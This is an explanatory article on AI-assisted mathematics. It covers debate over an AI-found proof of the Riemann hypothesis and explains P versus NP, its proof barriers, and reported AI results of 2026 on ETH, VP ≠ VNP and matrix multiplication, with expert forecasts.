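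A more radical objection is that Alpöge hasn't released a proof at all. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They point out that mathematicians' own proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so flawless logic can't be what makes a proof valuable.

This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it shows less than the title of their article suggests. Mathematicians have spent decades proving that other results hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption, whatever we call the Lean code. Mathematicians can use a result they know is correct even if nobody can explain it.

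People had a similar dispute in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. But mathematicians knew why checking those cases would be enough. With the Riemann proof, they understand the final steps but not yet how the hardest estimate works.

Understanding the proof matters more than usual because almost nobody doubted that the hypothesis was true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said. In March, Terence Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated.

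It is too early to say whether the proof contains either. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated his analysis. Alpöge's description instead suggests a new connection, because he says theta lifts can stand in for the repeated zeros in Stepanov's method. Brute-force search could still have found that connection, and mathematicians could still learn from it.

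Alpöge thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Calegari thinks a proof and the understanding of it are now "two quite different things", and he wrote that "the work on RH can begin". Sernau's work shows that AI can speed up part of this process, because Lean can confirm at every stage that a simplified proof is still valid. No comparable test can confirm that an explanation has made someone understand.

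### What the Clay institute has to decide

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved, according to IBTimes Australia. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said it hasn't decided how to apply its pre-AI rules to this proof.

The two-year wait has probably not started, because a code archive on a personal website is unlikely to count as a qualifying publication. If a journal published a complete account in early 2027, the institute could not normally consider an award before 2029.

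The institute may also find it hard to decide whose solution it is. Alpöge has promised to write the argument up properly, but someone else could publish a complete, readable version first. That person would be relying on a proof Claude helped to find, and perhaps on a shorter version Claude wrote. The rule on sharing an award for earlier insights has no provision for insights that came from a machine.

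## P versus NP: what the question asks and why it is a special test

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers, P versus NP is about the work of solving problems, including finding proofs. A solution could therefore change how machines do mathematics. The problem was still open on 24 November 2026, although AI systems had proved results close to it.

### A problem that is easy to check

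In the problem called satisfiability, a computer receives a list of conditions on variables, each of which can be true or false. It has to determine whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions at once. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, gives a small example with three variables, x, y and z:

- At least one of them is true.
- At least one of them is false.
- x equals y.
- y equals z.

The last two conditions make all three variables equal, which contradicts the others, so no assignment works. A computer could also find this by trying all eight assignments. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if someone proposes an assignment, the computer can check it almost instantly by going through the conditions once.

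NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in this way, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch within the same limit. Doubling the input quadruples the work for a method that takes n² steps, while adding just one variable doubles the work for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check a proposed "yes" by solving the problem itself. The open question is whether NP contains any problems that are not in P.

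Some methods are faster than trying every assignment. In the version of the problem called 3SAT, each condition joins at most three variables, or their negations, with "or". By 2017, computer scientists could solve 3SAT with n variables in roughly (4/3)ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, 100 variables would take under an hour (about 3 trillion steps), but 200 would take about 300 million years. AI systems have since improved on this, but not by enough to show that 3SAT is in P.

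### Why one problem stands for thousands

A fast method for 3SAT would also solve problems that seem unrelated to logic, such as colouring a map in red, green and blue so that neighbouring regions differ. Each region A has three variables, "A is red", "A is green" and "A is blue", and a condition that at least one of them is true. For each pair of neighbours A and B, another condition is "A is not red or B is not red", with matching conditions for green and blue. Any assignment that meets all these conditions gives a valid colouring.

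In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that a similar translation exists for every problem in NP. A computer checking a solution is a network of simple logic gates, so a 3SAT problem can represent it with a variable for each gate's output and conditions that describe how the gates work. An NP problem to which all the others translate is called NP-complete. Researchers have since found thousands besides 3SAT, including map colouring and versions of route planning. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would show that P = NP.

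### Why most experts expect P ≠ NP

The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his colleagues on whether P equals NP. In 2002, 61 respondents expected P ≠ NP and 9 expected P = NP. In 2012, the numbers were 126 and 9. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%.

The best argument that P and NP differ comes from the thousands of problems known to be NP-complete and the thousands known to be in P. If a single problem were in both groups, P would equal NP, but no one has found one, even where the groups come very close. For example, in 3SAT with exactly three different variables in every condition, random values meet 7/8 of the conditions on average, because only one of the eight combinations of values breaks any given condition. A fast method can guarantee that fraction. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if a fast method could guarantee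 even slightly more, such as 88%, whenever all the conditions can be met at once, P would equal NP.

It makes sense that the two groups never overlap if P ≠ NP, but it is a strange coincidence if P = NP. The argument is weaker against the possibility that NP-complete problems have polynomial-time methods that are too slow to be useful, because researchers would then have seen much the same pattern, with a sharp line between problems that have quick methods and problems that don't. Donald Knuth, one of the best-known computer scientists, believes that P = NP.

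### What a proof has to rule out

A proof that P ≠ NP has to cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has imagined. People have announced hundreds of flawed proofs. Many of them amount to the claim that an algorithm must take at least one step to reject each of the 2ⁿ assignments.

The number of possible assignments cannot by itself prove that a problem is hard, because the same argument would also prove an easy problem hard. If each condition joins only two variables, there are just as many assignments, but the problem is easy. Given the condition "x or y", making x false forces y to be true, which may force other values in turn, so a computer can follow these consequences instead of trying every assignment.

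Vinay Deolalikar's attempt, which made the news in 2010, failed a subtler version of the test. He relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3SAT problems. Critics pointed out that the solutions to another problem have the same properties, even though a computer can solve that problem quickly. Each of its conditions requires either an odd or an even number of certain variables to be true, so the computer can eliminate one variable at a time, as in school algebra.

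Researchers have found three barriers that apply the same kind of test to whole families of arguments.

### Relativization

Diagonalization is the oldest way to prove that a problem is hard. Suppose a fast program could predict whether any given program will stop within 2ⁿ steps. Someone could then write a second program that obtains the prediction about itself, runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such fast program exists. This proves that some problems solvable in exponential time are outside P.

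The argument involves running programs but not looking at how they work, so it would still be valid if every computer could consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. Mathematicians say that such an argument relativizes. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P = NP with some oracles and P ≠ NP with others. An argument that relativizes can't prove P ≠ NP, because it would also prove P ≠ NP with the oracles that make them equal.

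An oracle that makes P and NP different can be a long list of random bits. Suppose the question is whether the first 2ⁿ bits contain a run of n ones. If someone points to the run, a computer can confirm it with n look-ups. Without that help, the computer has to search an exponentially long list. An oracle that makes P and NP equal can be one that solves every problem requiring only a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include every problem in NP, and a computer with this oracle gains nothing from being shown a proposed solution.

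### Natural proofs

In the 1980s researchers turned to arguments that do depend on a computation's inner workings. They studied circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and looked for properties that no function computed by a small circuit could have. They showed, for example, that a small circuit with only a few layers of gates can't compute parity, the function that tells whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Flipping any input bit changes the parity, and a circuit with so few layers can't be that sensitive to its input unless it is enormous.

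Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in the 1990s why this approach had stalled. They called a proof natural if the property it relies on is easy to test for, given a full table of a function's values, and is shared by a reasonable fraction of random functions. High sensitivity meets both criteria. But cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, which no feasible test can distinguish from random ones. A natural proof that worked against all small circuits would provide a test that could, because many random functions would have the property and no pseudorandom function would. So if the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can work against all small circuits.

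Diagonalization avoids this barrier because it targets a specially constructed problem, not a property that random functions share. A proof of P ≠ NP has to avoid both barriers.

### Algebrization

Around 1990 researchers found a technique, arithmetization, that gets past relativization. It uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces logic with arithmetic:

- "x and y" becomes xy.
- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
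- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy.

These formulas give the right answers when x and y are 0 or 1, but a computer can also evaluate them at other numbers. This helps because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d numbers. So a computer can expose a false claim about a polynomial, with high probability, by checking it at one number chosen at random from a large set. Relativization doesn't block such arguments, because an ordinary oracle has no gates to turn into arithmetic.

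In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetization is not enough either. They considered oracles that also give values of a matching polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. The known results from arithmetization hold with every such oracle, but with one of them P equals NP. A proof of P ≠ NP must therefore use a fact about computation that stops being true when computers can consult such an oracle.

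None of this makes a proof impossible. In 2011 Ryan Williams proved a theorem that gets past all three barriers. He found an algorithm slightly faster than brute force for analysing one type of circuit, and combined it with diagonalization to show that small circuits of that type can't solve certain extremely hard problems. Aaronson calls the theorem "laughably weak" compared with the ultimate goal, but admires how it brought together almost all the known techniques. Perhaps a machine could prove P ≠ NP by similarly combining existing ideas.

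### Gödel's letter

The Clay Mathematics Institute dates the problem to 1971, but the logician Kurt Gödel described something very close to it in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann on 20 March 1956. Von Neumann died the following year. Urquhart (2010) reports in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter came to light around 1989.

In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), Gödel considered a machine that takes a mathematical statement and a number n and determines whether the statement has a proof n symbols long. This is an NP problem if the proofs are in a standard formal system, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. A fast method that answered only yes or no could also be used to find the proof. A program could test whether there is a proof that starts with a particular symbol, try other symbols until the answer is yes, and then repeat the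 process for the next position.

Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps needed to search for a proof n symbols long would grow with n on the best possible machine. If it grew only as kn or kn², for some constant k, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. If the search took 100n² steps, for instance, looking for a proof a million symbols long would take 10¹⁴ steps, or a little over a day at a billion steps a second.

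Gödel thought such slow growth was entirely possible, though most experts now believe it isn't. He noted that mathematicians had found comparable shortcuts for other finite problems, and wondered about testing whether a number is prime. In 2002 three computer scientists in India found a polynomial-time algorithm for testing primes, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

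Aaronson points out that a practical algorithm of this kind could also settle the other Millennium problems if their formal proofs are no longer than about a trillion symbols. The shortest version of the Riemann proof, at 76,000 lines, is far below that limit. However, the algorithm wouldn't identify which statements were worth proving, so Thomas Wolf could still object that it didn't produce the important questions.

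### Four possible outcomes

If an AI system found a practical algorithm showing that P = NP, people could test the algorithm without understanding why it worked, for example by using it to break most of the cryptography on the internet. The discovery would be extraordinary, but theorems later proved with the algorithm would provide almost no evidence of general intelligence, because a simple program that could do nothing else could run the algorithm and prove them. A narrow system would be about as likely as a generally intelligent one to produce the next famous proof, so that proof would barely change the odds that the system behind it was generally intelligent.

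A system could also prove that P = NP without producing a useful algorithm. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but for an input of length 10 it would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. A proof might also establish that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it, as has happened for some problems about networks. Levin's method would provide an algorithm even then, by running every possible program in parallel and checking their outputs until one gives a solution. If P = NP, this method finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, but it is far too slow to use. A system that proved P = NP without finding a practical algorithm would still have shown great mathematical ability, and it would be hard to argue that it had just followed expert opinion. It would need that same ability for its next proof, because the algorithm would be too slow to help.

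A proof of P ≠ NP would have fewer practical consequences. It wouldn't show that today's cryptography is secure, because a code has to be hard to break for typical keys, and P ≠ NP guarantees only that some cases are hard. But an AI system that proved it would have found an argument that covers every possible algorithm and gets past all three barriers. That would be strong evidence of mathematical ability, though outsiders would still need to know how much people had guided the system.

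The remaining possibility is that P versus NP is independent, meaning the usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove either answer. Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* surveyed the idea without estimating its likelihood, but by 2017 he considered it unlikely. The known independence results fall into five classes, and P versus NP fits none of them. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi also showed that if the methods behind some of those results could prove P ≠ NP independent, NP-complete problems would have almost polynomial-time algorithms for infinitely many input lengths.

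A system that proved P versus NP independent of the usual axioms would have done something unprecedented in logic. The possibility of independence also makes failure harder to interpret, because if neither answer can be proved from those axioms, no mathematician could find a proof from them either, and an AI system's failure to find one wouldn't count against it.

### P ≠ NP would not stop machines from doing mathematics

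P ≠ NP would not by itself imply that machines can never replace mathematicians. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), a position paper about the OpenAI model of that year, argues for a related limit on machines. It says that reasoning is computationally so hard that no language model will ever be able to solve an "arbitrary" reasoning problem.

P ≠ NP would mean that no algorithm quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem. As Aaronson notes, this limit would plausibly apply to human brains as well, so it doesn't distinguish machines from people. Mathematicians don't have to prove arbitrary statements. They succeed by choosing ones with structure they can exploit, and a machine can do the same. It could therefore outdo people with methods that are imperfect but better than theirs.

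In 2017 Aaronson wrote that presumably nobody would search by brute force for a formal proof of up to a billion lines. In 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they did it without a fast method for every NP problem. Their success is therefore not evidence that P = NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would also not be evidence that machines had reached their limit.

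### GPT-4's dialogue about P versus NP

An early attempt to apply a language model to the problem was much less successful. In *Large Language Model for Science*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2023) led GPT-4 through 97 rounds of questions and answers and reported that it had reasoned its way to P ≠ NP. They began by asking for the philosophical problem behind the question, because they feared that a direct request for a proof would make the model repeat existing work. They also gave it roles such as "a wise philosopher" and an expert mathematician. They used the first 14 rounds to produce a plan and the other 83 to try to carry it out.

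The researchers already knew what they wanted to prove, and two of them, Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou, had posted their own claimed proof earlier that year. The dialogue used the same kind of puzzle as that proof did, a kind that Xu had helped to devise in 2000. Each puzzle has n variables with d possible values each, and rules about which combinations are allowed. The plan was to make a solvable puzzle unsolvable with a small change, and to argue that no algorithm could tell the two versions apart without an exhaustive search.

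The argument fails near the end. In round 91, the researchers told GPT-4 that its contradiction didn't follow and that it shouldn't assume a particular algorithm. GPT-4 still assumed that an algorithm would work by solving puzzles with one variable fewer. It then claimed a contradiction on the grounds that solvable and unsolvable puzzles would be hard to tell apart, which it was supposed to prove. When the researchers asked for more rigour, GPT-4 replied that the change to the puzzle became "negligible" as the puzzle grew. But that change was supposed to determine whether the puzzle had a solution.

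Even in its last two answers, GPT-4 agreed only that proving the required lower bound would establish P ≠ NP, and it noted that finding such a proof was a major open question. The dialogue produced a plan and a lot of fluent mathematical text, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 could do research of this kind, because experts chose the route, corrected the model along the way and still didn't get a valid proof.

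Dong and colleagues acknowledged needing human guidance, repeated sampling and manual checking. They also complained that tools such as Lean could capture only formal deductions, not the meaning of the symbols. A check of the formal deductions would have been more useful for this argument, because Lean would not have accepted "negligible" as a reason.

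## AI results close to P versus NP

Nobody had publicly settled P versus NP by 4 December 2026. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) called it unsolved on 27 November, and the following week's headlines on *Math*, AIAIAI.FYI's news aggregator, include no claim of a solution. The closest thing to one was a hoax described in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Martin Shkreli claimed on 4 December that someone had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, and Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it.

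People also continue to announce their own solutions. *Graph-Based Deterministic Polynomial Algorithm for NP Problems* (Lee, 2025) claims that P = NP, but there is no sign that experts accept the argument. In 2025 Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou, who had taken part in the GPT-4 dialogue, claimed in a journal article that P ≠ NP. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) replies that their argument depends on an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake.

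The AI results of autumn 2026 are more serious. They include a faster algorithm for 3SAT, a proof of the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and a claim about exactly how fast computers can multiply matrices.

### A faster algorithm for 3SAT

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP because it limits how much anyone can speed up 3SAT. The earlier record was about (4/3)ⁿ steps for n variables, or 2^(0.415n). If ETH is true, better algorithms could lower the 0.415, but not below some fixed number above zero.

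On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that go below any such limit. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, log log n divided by √log n approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and they still work if each condition joins four or any other fixed number of variables.

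But the exponent falls extremely slowly. The table below shows the exponent as a fraction of n, using logarithms to base 2 and assuming that the unspecified constant is 1:

| Number of variables | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.415 | 1.06 |
| 1 million | 0.415 | 0.97 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.415 | 0.66 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.415 | 0.32 |

For 100 variables, the new formula gives more steps than trying every assignment. It gives fewer steps than the old method only above about 2⁴⁵¹ variables, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that the real algorithms do even worse than the formula, and that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

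The algorithm improves so slowly because it works in levels, and each level squares the number of nodes in a network while reducing the exponent by a constant factor. The √log n in the formula suggests that halving the exponent takes about two levels. At that rate, a network of a thousand nodes would grow to a trillion nodes for the first halving and to 10⁴⁸ for the second.

### The review of the refutation

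OpenAI says that its model found a proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Three researchers then spent ten days making the proof more readable. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its model had found an almost identical proof, also on 16 October. Impagliazzo called the coincidence a complete shock, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

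If the two efforts were independent, luck is unlikely to explain either, and their similarity suggests that the argument was a fairly natural next step for a strong enough system. But a rumour about a rival had prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, so outsiders can't assume that neither company knew what the other was doing.

Both companies published Lean proofs. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker running time than its paper, but one that is still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

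Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to lead an independent review of OpenAI's proof. They warned that their participation did not certify it and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. The reviewers do not appear to have published any findings by early December. *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, in The News, summarises their first reactions, which are all they have given. Williams, who had long doubted ETH, felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised but said that existing research on ETH would not disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain how they had thought of the proof.

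The choice of reviewers was controversial. A day before the announcement, OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel had recommended that companies not give selected people early access to results. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the panel worried about unequal access, biased selection and companies using the experts' reputations for credibility.

Brunner and colleagues already treat ETH as false without waiting for the review, while *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) still describes the result as a claim. The two Lean proofs make a basic error unlikely, but the review could still explain the argument and show where else it applies.

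### How far this is from P = NP

Hundreds of papers had used ETH to argue that other problems are hard; Anthropic put the total at more than 800. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Brunner and colleagues argue that most of these papers need only a small change, replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. According to this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability with an exponent of L^0.99, or any other fixed power below 1, where L is the length of the input. The new algorithms don't come close to violating it. At 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables, n^0.99 is about a thousandth of n, while the formula in the table still gives about a third of n.

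One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point in a flat network exactly once. ETH implies that the exponent for this problem must grow at least as fast as √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or n raised to any other fixed power below one half. Researchers can no longer distinguish √n from slightly smaller exponents, such as √n divided by log n, but the problem remains about as hard as they thought.

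The new 3SAT algorithm does change some conclusions, including one about Cluster Editing. In this problem, the task is to add or remove at most k links so that a network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Researchers had used ETH to refute a conjecture about fast algorithms for it. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) turns the 3SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing whose running time grows more slowly than cᵏ for every c above 1, which would be impossible if ETH were true.

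Other problems seem to get no benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which all parts of a solution must be connected. The natural way to translate this requirement into logic uses about n log n variables, and the extra variables add more running time than the new algorithm saves.

P = NP would require a far larger improvement. The exponent would have to fall to a fixed multiple of log L, because L³, for example, is the same as 2^(3 log L). Brunner and colleagues describe the stages in between. For an input of length 1 million, the exponents are roughly:

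- 967,000 for the new formula, taking the length as the number of variables and the constant as 1.
- 1,000 for an algorithm that takes 2^√L steps, which would refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis.
- 400 for one that takes 2^((log L)²) steps, which is still slower than polynomial.
- 60 for one that takes L³ steps, which would prove that P = NP.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implies P ≠ NP, but P and NP could still differ if ETH is false. Refuting ETH would therefore remove one reason to believe P ≠ NP without providing much evidence that P = NP.

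### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. The conjecture is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of processing bits. VP contains the polynomials that such circuits can compute with a reasonable number of gates, and VNP is a larger class that corresponds to NP.

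The usual example uses two formulas for a square table of numbers, called a matrix. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, both formulas combine every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half, while the permanent adds them all.

A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A computer can find the determinant in a few thousand operations by subtracting multiples of one row from another until most of the entries are zero, which doesn't change the determinant. These subtractions do change the permanent, so the shortcut doesn't work for it, and the best known methods take roughly 2ⁿ operations for an n × n matrix. Every polynomial in VNP can be translated into a permanent, just as every problem in NP can be translated into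 3SAT. VP ≠ VNP therefore means that no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent.

Aaronson gives the two lower bounds on the size of the circuit:

Anthropic: exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n))

OpenAI: exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n))

The Ω means "at least some constant times". With that constant set to 1, Anthropic's bound can be written as n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), which makes it easier to compare with a polynomial. The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, even n¹⁰⁰. But the exponent grows very slowly. Using natural logarithms, it is only about 2.4 when n is a million, and OpenAI's is about 1.9. Computing the permanent could take close to 2ⁿ operations, so neither proof shows how hard the problem is.

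### Compression followed by diagonalization

Aaronson's first impression was that both papers use a difficult "compression" step and then diagonalization. In outline, such a proof assumes that the permanent has small circuits and uses this assumption to compress certain long computations into short ones. The diagonalization step then constructs a polynomial that no short computation can produce. But one of the compressed computations would have to produce it, and this contradiction shows that the permanent can't have small circuits.

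Aaronson thought the proofs should evade the natural-proofs barrier because they end in diagonalization, which targets one specially constructed polynomial. He did not yet know how they get past an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, and he stressed that he had so far understood little of the papers.

Anthropic's Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked its work. People still need to compare the Lean definitions of VP and VNP with Valiant's.

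A proof of VP ≠ VNP does not prove P ≠ NP, because a computer program can do more than add and multiply. It can also inspect individual bits, compare numbers and choose what to do next, and the new bounds don't apply to programs that do these things. The proofs also exclude number systems in which adding and subtracting are the same operation, such as one that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. In those systems the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

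The two questions are still connected. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser showed, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, that if VP equalled VNP, small circuits of ordinary logic gates could solve every problem in NP. Most experts believe small circuits can't do this, and proving it would be a stronger result than P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP was a step towards that proof. Lower bounds on the size of ordinary circuits have been much harder to prove. As of 2022, the best one for any explicitly described problem was only about 3.1 gates per input bit.

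### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A day later, OpenAI claimed to have found exactly how the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size. The school method takes about n³ steps for n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix takes about n^2.81 steps, because doubling n multiplies the work by seven. Researchers call the lowest possible exponent ω, and they spent the following decades lowering the best known upper bound on it.

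OpenAI's October release had already brought the exponent down to 9/4. The paper of 24 November claims that no method can achieve a lower one. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices would take 10¹² steps by the school method, 10⁹ with an exponent of 9/4, and 10⁸ if the lowest possible exponent, ω, were 2, as many experts expected.

The matrix multiplication exponent ω can't be below 2, because the product of two n×n matrices has n² entries and a computer has to produce them all. Proving that ω is higher than 2 means ruling out every possible method that takes close to n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected this to be "all that much easier than P ≠ NP". The same evening, OpenAI released matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Both are about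 N√log N, compared with N log N for the method engineers have used since the 1960s.

Root.cz says that OpenAI has formalised the main claims about matrices and the Fourier transform in Lean. However, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Scientific American report of 1 December, the matrix proof was not fully verified and the algorithms were too impractical to use.

The matrix result is less closely related to P versus NP than its difficulty suggests. Matrix multiplication is already known to be in P, since even the school method takes n³ steps, and the new proof concerns which polynomial describes the number of steps needed. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that no polynomial number of steps is enough for some problem in NP. The matrix bound is also on the number of arithmetic operations, so it has the same limitation as the bounds for the permanent. Root.cz reports that several of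 the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. If so, AI systems may have found a method that works on many problems, but nobody has published an extension of it to ordinary computation.

### How experts changed their estimates

Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. His odds fell from about 32:1 to 19:1, then rose to 24:1. The drop implies that he thought ETH was about 1.7 times as likely to fail if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. The results were extraordinary mathematics, but he considered them weak evidence about P versus NP.

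Williams may have moved further toward P = NP. A post by twyman, which relies on an explanation by Claude, reports that Williams thought computer scientists should now give it more weight. The post also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought P ≠ NP more likely. Both accounts are second-hand and give no probabilities.

Aaronson changed his mind much more about how soon a proof might come. On 24 November he wrote that it might come the next day or in a year and that nobody knew. After the matrix result he wrote that he felt for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". In June, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) had already asked whether an AI-generated proof was near. A comment under Aaronson's 24 November post mentions a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof.

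Specialists quoted by RBC-Ukraine were more cautious. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented but said researchers needed time to study the VP ≠ VNP proofs and see where the methods apply. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thought that the results might bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that solving the problem would probably take new approaches.

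Aaronson's best argument is that AI systems recently proved lower bounds that he and others had thought were almost as hard as P versus NP. That is a good reason to distrust experts' estimates of what is out of reach, including P versus NP itself. But the matrix problem could also have been easier than it looked. The November lower bounds are all for arithmetic, where researchers have more structure to work with. A comparable bound for circuits of ordinary logic gates would be much stronger evidence that a proof of P ≠ NP is near.

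### Unpublished results about encryption

On 25 November, Aaronson also wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had unpublished cryptographic results, though he was much less sure what they were. Five days later, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, which underlie some of the codes designed to withstand quantum computers. One describes a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

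On 2 December, the US National Security Agency issued an advisory about encryption. Mowshowitz says that other results from OpenAI and Anthropic prompted it, but these are unpublished, so outsiders can't confirm their content. RMF24 reported that there was no public confirmation that any AI model had broken widely used encryption.

Even a confirmed break of a code might reveal little about P versus NP. Many codes depend on problems such as factoring large numbers, which nobody has shown to be NP-complete. A fast method for factoring could therefore exist even if P ≠ NP.

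## What forecasters expected, and what happened

Aaronson revised his view of P versus NP within weeks, but others had put dates or probabilities on prize-level results years in advance. Events have tested their forecasts about mathematics more than those about Nobel Prizes, since Kitano's target date, for example, is 2050. Most forecasters expected AI to solve a famous problem in the 2030s or later, but it did so in 2026. Several of the forecasts are still unresolved, though, because of how the questions were worded.

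### Surveys of experts

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about such milestones since 2016. In its first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, and expected 20 of them within ten years. In its 2023 survey, the group asked when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The typical answer was around 2050, about the same date respondents gave for machines outperforming people at every task. The surveys do not assign anyone to decide whether a milestone has been reached.

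The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a more exact question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's regular surveys of AI specialists, economists and policy researchers. The institute asked them whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium problems by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, it collected answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

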